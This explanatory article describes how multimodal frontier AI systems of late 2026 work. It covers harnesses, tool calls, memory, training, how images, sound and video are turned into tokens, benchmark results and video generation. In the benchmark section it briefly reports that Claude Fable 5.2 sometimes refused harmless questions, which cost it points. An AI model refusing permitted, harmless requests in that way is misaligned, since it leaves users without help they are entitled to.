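# What multimodal frontier AI models can do with the web, software tools and persistent memory

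## The parts of the system: model, harness, tools and memory

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family, the leading public models of December 2026, are both frontier and multimodal. They read documents and pictures, reason at length before answering, search the web, run programs and operate ordinary software. People still use them to answer questions, but also give them jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days.

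The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a sequence of data and returns probabilities for what comes next. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness (or scaffold), fetches web pages, opens spreadsheets and keeps notes for later. Users interact with the whole system, and it is often hard to tell which part caused a success or a failure.

### One job from start to finish

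Suppose a user uploads a recording of an hour-long sales meeting and a spreadsheet of last year's orders, links to three competitors' websites, and asks for a four-page report comparing prices.

The harness first assembles the input: standing instructions from the developer, a description of each available tool, any notes from earlier sessions, and the request with its attachments. All of this is converted into tokens, the units of data that a model processes. A token may be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. The context window is the number of tokens that the model can attend to at once. For the leading models it is about a million, or some 750,000 English words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, with up to 922,000 for the input and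 128,000 for a single answer.

Gemini 4 Neon accepts sound directly. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not, so their harness must first send the recording to a separate transcription model and pass on the text, which leaves out the speakers' tone of voice. The harness can paste every row of the spreadsheet into the context window, or leave the file on disk and let the model query it by writing short programs. With forty thousand rows, writing programs uses fewer tokens and gives correct totals.

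The model now produces output one token at a time, each token depending on all those before it. It usually starts with a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer. Here the model might write that someone in the meeting put a competitor's price at $40, and that the competitor's website should show whether that is correct. Users can pay for more or less reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer documentation for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max".

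The model then makes a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something. The model has no connection to the web, so it writes a short passage in a fixed format, with the name of a tool (such as web search) and the words to search for. The harness recognises the format, checks that the user permits such a search, runs it, and adds the result to the end of the record. The model then runs again on the longer record. The competitor's site lists $45, so the model uses its next tool call to write a line in a notes file, recording that the meeting's figure is out of date and where the new one came from. It checks the other two websites in the same way, calls a program to total the orders, and makes a last call to write the report to a file. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

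A model running in such a loop is an agent. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, uses the word more narrowly, to mean only the model with its prompting, which picks the next action. In the survey's terms, the harness handles the control loop, the protected environment in which tools run, reading and writing memory, recovering from errors, and managing subagents. A subagent is another copy of a model that works on part of the job with its own context window. In the example, a lead model could give one website to each of three subagents and receive three short summaries instead of three long pages. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model coordinated hundreds of subagents in testing, and sometimes more than a thousand.

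The loop is expensive because the model retains nothing from one run to the next, so each step's input must include the record so far. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test report by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, about a hundred to one, for the firm's set of benchmarks with the model at its highest effort setting. Much of the input was presumably repeated material. An average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Developers reduce the cost by storing the processed form of text that the model has already read. Anthropic charges $8 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million stored ones.

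Chen and colleagues find that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They consider it an open problem how much of an agent's success is due to the model and how much to the harness, and there is evidence that the balance shifts as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even in harnesses that supplied extra tools. The result shows that a stronger model can make some of the supporting software unnecessary, but it does not establish that harnesses matter less in office work, because it comes from a single old game with plenty of walkthroughs online.

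### Long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory

Advertisements and even research papers tend to conflate task length, context window and memory, which Chen and colleagues treat as separate properties. They call a task's length its horizon, meaning the number of dependent decisions or actions the task requires, regardless of who or what attempts it. The context window is a property of the model. Memory is a property of the whole system and describes whether information from one moment is still available later. Chen and colleagues include memory between steps as well as between sessions. Persistent memory, in the stricter sense, is what remains available after a session ends.

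Each can occur without the others. A long task, for example, can be done with a small context window and no persistent memory. An agent whose model has a context window of only 30,000 tokens could convert two thousand program files from one language to another. After every file, the harness replaces the working record with a one-paragraph summary, a technique called compaction, and then opens the next file. The job runs to many thousands of steps, but the model only ever sees a small part of it at once, and the harness deletes the whole record when the job ends. With this method, a summary may omit something that a later file depends on.

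A system can have a large context window but no persistent memory. If a lawyer pastes in a 900-page contract and asks which clause governs termination, the model can answer in one step, but when the lawyer opens a new session the next morning, the system has no record of the contract or the lawyer. Memory can also be useful without a large context window. For example, an assistant might store a user's preference for prices in euros and apply it in every conversation for a year, even though each conversation is only a few lines long.

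The sales report takes perhaps forty steps, and the transcript and web pages fill a fair part of the context window. The line about the $45 price will be useful next month only if the notes file is kept after the session ends. Larger jobs show more clearly why a big window isn't enough. Anthropic described Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks, but *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation for the next version, gives a context window of one million tokens. Work on that scale doesn't fit in the window, so the harness has to carry information forward in summaries and files.

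A memory facility also helps some models more than others. Anthropic had Fable 5 and an earlier model, Opus 4.8, play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for lasting notes. The files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is the developer's own figure, from a single game, but the comparison is informative because both models had the same facility. The model still needs the skill to write useful notes in the files the harness provides, and to reread them at the right moment.

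### How developers train the models

In the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous quantity of data, hides what comes next, and has the model predict it. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that followed, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model acquires grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning along the way, because they all help with prediction. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate as sources. For other media, developers add recordings and pictures with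 descriptions attached. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, on a model that generates video, mentions sound and video with captions at several levels of detail. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas for this stage of training GPT-6 Astra. The data stop at some date, and the model can learn of later events only through its input or its tools. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that date is 18 May 2026, according to TrustList.

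Training on prediction produces a model that can continue a text but cannot yet finish a job. To teach it to finish jobs, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt steers further training. The most convenient tasks are verifiable ones, whose results a program can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests or a formal mathematical proof. Suppose the model tries sixteen times to repair a faulty program and four attempts pass. Training makes the token sequences of those four more probable and the others less probable. Since the sequences include reasoning traces and tool calls, the model also learns habits of work, such as checking a sum or searching again after a poor result. The method works less well on longer tasks, because a single pass or fail at the end of five hundred steps gives little information about which step went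 wrong. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps as well. The method also depends on results that can be checked. A program can verify the totals in the sales report, but it can hardly judge whether the report picked out what mattered in the meeting. For that, developers have to rely on people or other models, whose judgement is slower or less dependable.

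### The leading models in December 2026

The newest versions all came out in November 2026: Fable 5.2 on the 9th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Neon is the middle model of its family. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Google positions Carbon for the hardest long tasks and Hydrogen for quick everyday ones.

The table compares each model's inputs, outputs and included tools. Some entries describe the nearest earlier version. The tools listed for Claude come from AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation of Amazon's cloud service. Those for GPT combine OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra with the guides in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*. The functions listed for Neon come from 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix.

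| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Text, images, PDF files | Text, images | Text, images, sound, video, PDF files |
| Produces | Text, including code | Text, including code | Text, including code |
| Context window (tokens) | 1 million | 1.05 million | About 1 million |
| Tools | Computer use, browser, command line, text editor (as for Fable 5) | Web search, computer use, file search, command line, code execution, image generation (as for GPT-6 Astra) | Computer use, code execution, file search, Google Search, Google Maps |
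| Memory | Memory tool (as for Fable 5) | Sessions that a user can resume, stored files, compaction; no separate memory tool listed | No memory tool listed |

Where the list has no memory tool, a developer can still build memory into the harness, and the companies' consumer apps may add their own.

"Fully multimodal" is therefore a matter of degree. Neon comes closest on input, but 凤凰网 notes that it generates neither images nor sound. All three models output text and produce other media indirectly. OpenAI's documentation lists image generation among the tools, which means that GPT-6 Astra writes a request and other software returns the picture. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 makes animations and educational videos with sound by writing code that produces them. Google uses specialised models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's technical summaries, has separate entries for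 Gemini 3.8 Audio, the image model Nano Banana 2.1, the music generator Lyria 3.5 and the video generator Veo 3. Even Gemini Omni Flash, which Google presents as a step towards creating "anything from any input", takes in text, images, sound and video but outputs only video with its soundtrack.

A product can work so smoothly that users don't notice its separate parts. Forlini reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed journalists a video of a person directing a computer by voice. The model does not accept sound, so another component must have turned the speech into text first.

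Sometimes even the written answer comes from a different model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when they flag a question in most Claude applications, Anthropic passes it to one of two older models, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos, reserved for approved organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable without the strong safeguards in those two fields. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback" because they cover Fable together with the models that stand in for it.

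## How models take in images, sound and video

Before a language model can use a photograph or a voice recording, other software must turn it into tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how their leading models do this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller model that anyone can download, describes one design in full. The details will differ in Claude, GPT or Gemini, but the steps illustrate the general problem of fitting pictures and sound into a limited number of tokens.

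### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. Nemotron cuts the grid into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch holds 768 numbers. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, converts each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content and its relation to the rest of the picture. The software then merges every four lists into one to save space. A small network called a projector converts the merged lists into the form that the language model uses for words, so that picture tokens and word tokens form a single sequence. NVIDIA first trained the projector alone, on 9.35 million samples of pictures with text, and then adjusted the encoder and the language model.

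A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and becomes 256 tokens. NVIDIA's previous model cut pictures into tiles. The new one uses dynamic resolution, in which the number of patches depends on the picture's size and shape and ranges from 1,024 to 13,312. A wide banner of 1,600 by 480 pixels gets 3,000 patches, or 750 tokens, and keeps its proportions. The upper limit is equivalent to a square picture about 1,840 pixels on a side, or about 3,300 tokens. The software has to shrink anything larger, which may make small print on a big engineering drawing illegible before the language model receives it.

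For sound, the software converts the recording to a single channel with 16,000 measurements a second, which discards the difference between left and right. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes how strong the sound is at each pitch. An audio encoder then shortens this record eightfold, so each token covers 80 milliseconds and a second of sound takes 12.5 tokens. The hour-long sales meeting from the earlier example would take 45,000 tokens.

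Video combines images and sound. The software picks frames at regular intervals, treats each as a picture, and arranges the picture and sound tokens in time order. This puts the tokens for a falling glass next to those for the crash, so the model can work out who shouted before the glass fell and who shouted after.

### The tokens in ten minutes and in two hours

Nemotron halves the number of picture tokens in video by fusing every two consecutive frames into one before the encoder processes them. The table assumes one frame a second at 512 by 512 pixels, or 256 tokens per frame before compression.

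| | Ten minutes | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 600 | 7,200 |
| Picture tokens, uncompressed | 153,600 | 1,843,200 |
| Picture tokens, frames fused in pairs | 76,800 | 921,600 |
| Sound tokens | 7,500 | 90,000 |
| Total, uncompressed | 161,100 | 1,933,200 |
| Total, frames fused in pairs | 84,300 | 1,011,600 |

Nemotron's context window is 256K, or 262,144 tokens. Ten minutes of video fits with or without compression, but two hours does not fit either way. Even compressed, two hours would fill the million-token windows of the leading models if they used as many tokens per frame. It would fit in Nemotron's window only if frames were sampled as rarely as every six seconds, for a total of 243,600 tokens with the sound. These are calculations, and both lengths exceed what NVIDIA supports. *nemotron-3-nano-omni-30b-a3b-reasoning* (2026), NVIDIA's page for developers using the model, limits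 video to two minutes, at 128 or 256 frames, and audio to one hour.

The measured counts are slightly higher than this arithmetic gives. For 512 frames of this size, NVIDIA measured about 141,000 tokens without compression, compared with a calculated 131,000, and 75,000 with compression, compared with 66,000. The extra tokens are presumably text that marks the frames. An optional second step compares each part of the picture with the same part a moment earlier and drops the half of the tokens that changed least, reducing the count to 42,000. With both compression and this second step, average accuracy on four video tests fell by less than half a point, and the wait for the first word of an answer fell by a third. Heavier pruning lowers accuracy more. When NVIDIA dropped 90% of the tokens, accuracy on a test of long videos fell from 67.2% to 61.0%.

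No compression scheme can restore what happened between the sampled frames. At one frame per second, a model misses 29 of every 30 frames from a camera that films 30 a second, so it can completely miss a card trick or a warning light that flashes for half a second. With 256 frames for a two-hour football match, the gap between frames is 28 seconds, long enough to miss a goal. The sound has no such gaps, so the model might still be able to infer the goal from the crowd's roar.

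### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 with a picture and 228 with text only. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

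The Google researchers looked for questions that models got wrong. Each original question had to be simple and familiar, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Variants had to cause a failure in a slightly larger group of models. Four people then tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept only the originals that at least three people solved. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 of 315 families remained.

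Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The ordinary score is the share of right answers. The stricter score for a family of four questions is the probability that all sixteen answers are right when four of the six attempts at each question are drawn at random. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that all four drawn answers are right is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions. A single mistake in the 24 attempts at a family lowers its score from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

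| Model | Right on one try | Consistently right | Consistent: maths and symbols | Consistent: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
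| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter score. Fable 5.2 lost about three points because it sometimes refused a harmless question or reached its length limit before answering.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and many answers were off by only one. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, attributed 72% to perception. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its consistent score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A longer chain of thought can catch an arithmetic mistake, but a model that has misperceived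 the number of mugs will reason from the wrong number.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. Their main evidence is that these models solve nearly every family of questions at least once. But a model counts as solving a family if it gets one right answer in sixteen attempts spread over four different questions, so it could still fail one of the four every time. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do this. It is right 97.8% of the time on one try and gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries, so nearly all its errors fall on questions it always gets wrong. Across all the models, such questions account for roughly half of the shortfall. The failures are also specific to particular variants. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few errors on the other three.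 "Unreliable" is a fair description of the weaker models, but the best one consistently fails a small number of questions.

Because the researchers looked for questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, the scores don't measure how often a model will err on everyday pictures. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions. Pictures accompany 58% of them, so perception errors are only moderately over-represented, and the exam excluded any kind of text question that models had already mastered by May. The comparison of reasoning levels is more reliable, since it tests the same model on the same questions. Most of the pictures came from Google's image generator, though models from other companies scored highest on questions with pictures.

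The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions that remained, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and the researchers attributed all the misses to human slips. Nobody asked people to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants. If a person missed each question independently at that rate, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time. People did worst on logic and on procedures such as listing the capital letters in a sentence, and best on vision, where the models were weakest.

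### Counting, tracing and comparing

Other tests from 2026 support the finding about perception, using questions collected differently. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture implies but doesn't show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models failed 16% of 2,876 questions in all three runs, including 62% of those on counting. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the comparison later, took sole first place in 11 of the 21 visual abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour.

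The gap between people and models is widest on tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 such problems, including following a rope through a tangle and counting the patches of fabric that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The models undercounted more as scenes grew more crowded, and usually lost a path within its first one or two steps. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting improved its score by eight points and increased the cost nearly a hundredfold.

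The design described above may explain this, because the encoder converts the picture once and all later reasoning draws on that fixed set of tokens. A model can shift its attention among them, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder left out. An agent can get around this by using tools to crop and enlarge the picture, or by writing a program that measures it. Fable 5 reached 50.6% this way, at an average of 14 minutes and $7.63 per problem. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a program misread a shadow or a rough texture and the model did not notice, even though it had access to the faulty result. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests in July, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the newest models may score much higher.

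### Long video

Many video tests do not require a model to use the video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 of them and found 35 on which a program given no frames scored nearly as well as a model given the full video. On 51 tests, models typically kept 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. The researchers therefore discarded questions that a model could answer from the text, from one frame or from shuffled frames, and kept the 840 hardest of the rest.

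On this set, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% as agents that could choose which frames to extract and enlarge. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher with these tools than with a fixed sample of frames, which suggests that the fixed sample caused much of its difficulty. All three agents did worse on videos longer than ten minutes. One question was about a five-minute clip from a furniture shop, and the agents had to count the price tags the camera wearer had touched since closing a drawer. The correct answer was four, but every agent answered one.

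The volunteers and the agents may not have answered the same questions, so their scores may not be comparable. *Video-MME-v2* (April 2026) reports a large human lead instead, with human experts at 94.9% and Gemini 3 Pro, then the best model tested, at 66.1%. Its 800 videos last ten minutes on average. When the score also rewarded consistency across related questions, the gap widened to 90.7 against 49.4. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro's consistency score was 38.2. The experts had also checked the questions for quality, so they knew the material unusually well, and Google has since replaced the model. Together, the two tests suggest that the best agents now beat casual viewers on hard questions about video, but it is still unclear whether they match attentive experts.

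Models do worse when they must identify when something happened in a video. *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on recordings of surgery. They averaged 41.7% on short segments and 37.9% on whole operations, and would have scored about ten points lower without the video. On questions about when an event occurred in a whole operation, they averaged 12.6%.

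### Speech with several speakers

The usual measure of speech transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. NVIDIA reports a rate of 1.57% for Nemotron on clean recordings of people reading books aloud, and 11.09% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The rate for meetings is about seven times as high, possibly because people in meetings interrupt each other, speak without a script and often sit far from the microphone. NVIDIA lists no human scores for comparison. The word error rate also doesn't measure whether a model correctly identifies who said what, which in many meetings matters as much as the words.

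At 150 words a minute, an 11% error rate would mean about a thousand mistakes in the transcript of the hour-long sales meeting, and the competitor's price could be one of them. Larger transcription models may well do better than Nemotron. But models that receive only the transcript, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can't check a doubtful word against the recording unless the harness gives them a tool for that.

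## How models produce speech, images and video

Software reads a picture by compressing it into a few hundred tokens, but generating one requires expanding a short description into hundreds of thousands of pixels that fit together. Models do this by predicting tokens in sequence, removing noise step by step, or combining the two methods.

### Predicting tokens and removing noise

In token prediction, a model generates a picture piece by piece, as it does a sentence. A separate network, the tokeniser, replaces each small patch of a picture with the number of the closest entry in a fixed list of perhaps 16,000 patterns. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a row of 1,024 numbers. The model learns to predict these numbers one after another, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. The method suits speech well, because the user can hear the beginning of a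 sentence while the model is still producing the end. Its weakness is that the model can't go back and correct a mistake, so if it draws the left eye too large, it has to fit the rest of the face around it.

Diffusion starts from random noise and refines the whole picture at once. In a common variant called flow matching, the training program takes a real picture *x* and some noise *ε* and mixes them:

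*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption, and learns to predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until *t* = 0. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. At *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 gives 0.8, the original brightness. The software needs many steps because pure noise is compatible with many different pictures, and the network's first prediction points toward a blurred average of them. For video, a diffusion model usually refines all the frames of a clip together, which keeps movement smooth but means long clips take a lot of computation.

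Some models use both methods. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids in which one network predicts text in sequence and generates pictures by a diffusion-style process. In *Context Unrolling in Omni Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a model that can first produce visual tokens as a rough plan and then draw the final picture from it. They also trained the model on video and 3D geometry.

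### One model or two

GPT-6 Astra can send a separate picture generator only a written description and any reference pictures that the generator accepts. If a user uploads a photograph of a living room and asks for a green sofa, a written description won't preserve the grain of the floorboards, so the harness has to pass on the photograph as well. The language model can check the result only if the harness returns the picture as input. A single model that processes language and generates images has the conversation, the photograph and its earlier pictures in one context.

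Yang and colleagues measured how much a visual plan adds to a written one. On GenEval 2, which tests whether pictures match detailed prompts, their model scored 29.3 when it drew directly, 43.9 when it first wrote a description of about 250 tokens, 48.0 when it first produced visual tokens, and 53.4 when it did both. When Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, wrote the description instead, the score was 52.2 without the visual tokens and 57.2 with them. The visual plan still helped, probably because layout is hard to put into words.

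But more shared context isn't always better. *UReason* (2026) tested eight open models that can both read and draw. Each of its 2,000 tasks required the model to work something out, such as a sum, before drawing the answer. The pictures improved when the models reasoned first, and improved much further when the models then drew from only the rewritten prompt at the end of their reasoning. The full reasoning contains rejected ideas and intermediate numbers, which may end up in the picture. A language model that sends a short prompt to a separate generator avoids this problem.

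Specialised generators also still produce better-looking video. On VBench, a set of video tests, Yang and colleagues report that their model scored 83.1 for visual quality, compared with 85.6 for Wan2.1 and 85.1 for Hunyuan Video, both specialised models. Their model was better at following the prompt, scoring 84.3 compared with 76.1 for Wan2.1 and 76.9 for Hunyuan Video. Its videos are limited to 12 seconds at 480 by 640 pixels, which Yang and colleagues call far behind the best specialised generators.

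### Gemini Omni Flash

Google released its video generator Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. The model card describes it as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers can generate video by predicting tokens or by removing noise, so this description doesn't show which method the model uses. When a developer requests a clip, the system returns a "thought" step before the video, which suggests that the model plans in text first.

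The preview for developers followed on 30 June, with clips of up to ten seconds at 720p. Version 1.1 was released in August. Google's technical specification, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists clips of three to ten seconds for that version, at 24 frames a second and up to 4K resolution, although the two highest resolutions are enlarged from a smaller picture. Google Cloud charged $0.10 per second of video. Version 1.2, released on 5 November, extended the maximum clip length to 15 seconds and cut the price by 30%, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

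Users can edit a clip through conversation, for example by asking for a cat to jump onto a man's lap and then, after seeing the result, for dimmer lights. Each request refers to the stored result of the previous one, so a developer who turns storage off can't continue editing that way. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer guide to version 1.1, recommends keeping instructions short, because long descriptions can cause unintended changes, and adding "Keep everything else the same". Uploaded clips can be at most ten seconds long, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't edit uploaded clips.

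Google's documents conflict on whether Gemini Omni accepts audio as input. *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the launch announcement, lists audio among the inputs that users can combine, but adds that only voice references would work at first. The model card lists audio without qualification. Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, however, marks audio "Not supported" in both *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* and *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*. The developer guide describes a model that processes text, images, audio and video together, but its list of limitations rules out audio references and notes that the system ignores the sound in reference videos. Most likely, the network can take in sound but Google has not opened that input to developers. The documents are clearer about output, since users can request music or dialogue for the soundtrack in the prompt.

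Google acknowledges that Omni can change what a person says in a video, but has withheld this ability while it studies how to offer it safely. Every clip carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect.

### Spoken conversation

A voice assistant can be a chain of three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. Each step adds a delay. If the software waits for 0.5 seconds of silence to confirm that the user has finished, then takes 0.2 seconds to transcribe, 0.6 to write the first sentence and 0.2 to start speaking, the user waits 1.5 seconds. In ordinary conversation, people typically reply after about 0.2 seconds.

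A speech-to-speech model takes in sound tokens and produces sound tokens without a transcript in between, which preserves the user's tone of voice. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds. Its earlier systems, which chained separate models together using transcripts, had averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. These are OpenAI's own figures for old models, and a chain built from today's faster models should respond more quickly.

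The chain's different advantage is that its middle part can be any text model, including Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Long reasoning is awkward in either design because callers don't want to wait through thirty seconds of silence. A developer can have a fast speech model keep the conversation going while a slower text model works on a hard question.

To handle interruptions, the software must keep listening while it speaks. When it detects the user's voice, it stops playback and cancels the rest of the reply. It must also cut the stored reply at the last word the user heard, or the model will later refer to things it never said aloud. The detector can mistake a cough or an encouraging "mm-hm" for an interruption. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams, so it doesn't need a separate rule to decide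 whose turn it is to speak. Kyutai reported a response delay of about 0.2 seconds.

### Generated pictures as an aid to reasoning

A model that can draw might solve problems better by sketching them, as people often do. Yang and colleagues tested this on about 200 questions about spatial relations between objects seen from different viewpoints. Their model answered 27.1% correctly without reasoning and 28.2% with a written chain of thought. Its accuracy was 30.2% when it first wrote down estimated camera positions, and 34.2% when it generated pictures of the scene from new viewpoints (above, below, left and right).

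The gain from the generated views is about 14 questions, so chance could account for much of it. The breakdown by question type also seems to contain a misprint. It lists 19.63% for positional questions without reasoning, but the total requires 29.63%. The improvement on those questions would then be 6 points instead of 16. In a second experiment, on estimating how far away each part of a picture is, visual tokens raised the share of accurate estimates from 83.2% to 84.0%. A written summary of what stood in front of what helped nearly as much, while a general description made almost no difference.

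Larger comparisons mostly find that drawing hurts performance. Wen and colleagues tested more than 30 models on 3,000 questions chosen because drawing a picture might help. Models that read and draw generally did worse than the reading-only models they were built from, and drawing before answering usually lowered their scores further. The exceptions were some spatial tasks, visual illusions and problems with several rounds of reasoning.

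Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, looked for the cause. A model read a question about a picture, described a second picture that would make the question easier, received it from a generator, and answered using both. Across 13 model-generator pairs and ten tasks, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average, with declines in 106 of the 130 combinations. The largest loss, 21 points, was on questions about small objects in detailed photographs. In one example, the generator replaced a small blue stool with a large white one, and the model answered from the altered picture.

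Scores improved consistently on only one task, judging whether an object would fit in a given place. For that task, a picture of the object in that place came close to showing the answer. The average gain was 13 points, but stronger models gained less. The weakest model gained about 23 points from a starting score of 45.7%, while the strongest, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did not improve on its 76.2%.

Yu and colleagues traced 66% of the failures they examined to the model requesting the wrong picture and 28% to the generator drawing it incorrectly. To test the drawing step separately, they took 43 questions where the model had asked to enlarge part of a photograph, and either cropped the original or had the generator redraw it. Accuracy was 72% with the crop and 51% with the redrawn version. This fits an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that agents answer visual questions much better when they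 can crop and enlarge images.

The results can be reconciled because Yang and colleagues' model always generated the same set of viewpoints, so it could not request the wrong image, the most common failure in the larger study. Training a model to generate images may improve its understanding of them even when it generates none while answering. *ReasonUni* (2026) trained a model to reason about images and reconstruct them, and its scores on four tests of understanding rose by 0.8 to 4 points while its image generation also improved. For visual questions today, a cropping tool is more likely to help than an image generator, but none of these studies included GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

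### Physics, continuity and lettering

In its launch announcement, Google promised that in Omni's videos "the physics hold up" and characters stay the same from one edit to the next. But the model card from the same month lists complex motion, complete consistency across edits and perfectly accurate text as remaining challenges. The card has no scores, only a promise to publish them when developers got access. The announcement illustrates the physics with sample clips, such as a marble racing along a track, but a company chooses its sample clips, so they are weak evidence of how often the model gets the physics wrong.

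Continuity is harder to maintain in longer videos. Version 1.1 can extend a clip ten seconds at a time, up to 40 seconds, and bases each extension on the last ten seconds. If a shop sign was last visible fifteen seconds ago, the model can no longer refer to it and must generate a new one when the camera turns back. Users can reduce the problem by supplying reference pictures of characters and objects, or fixing the first and last frames of a shot. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the newest version is meant to be more consistent and follow references more closely.

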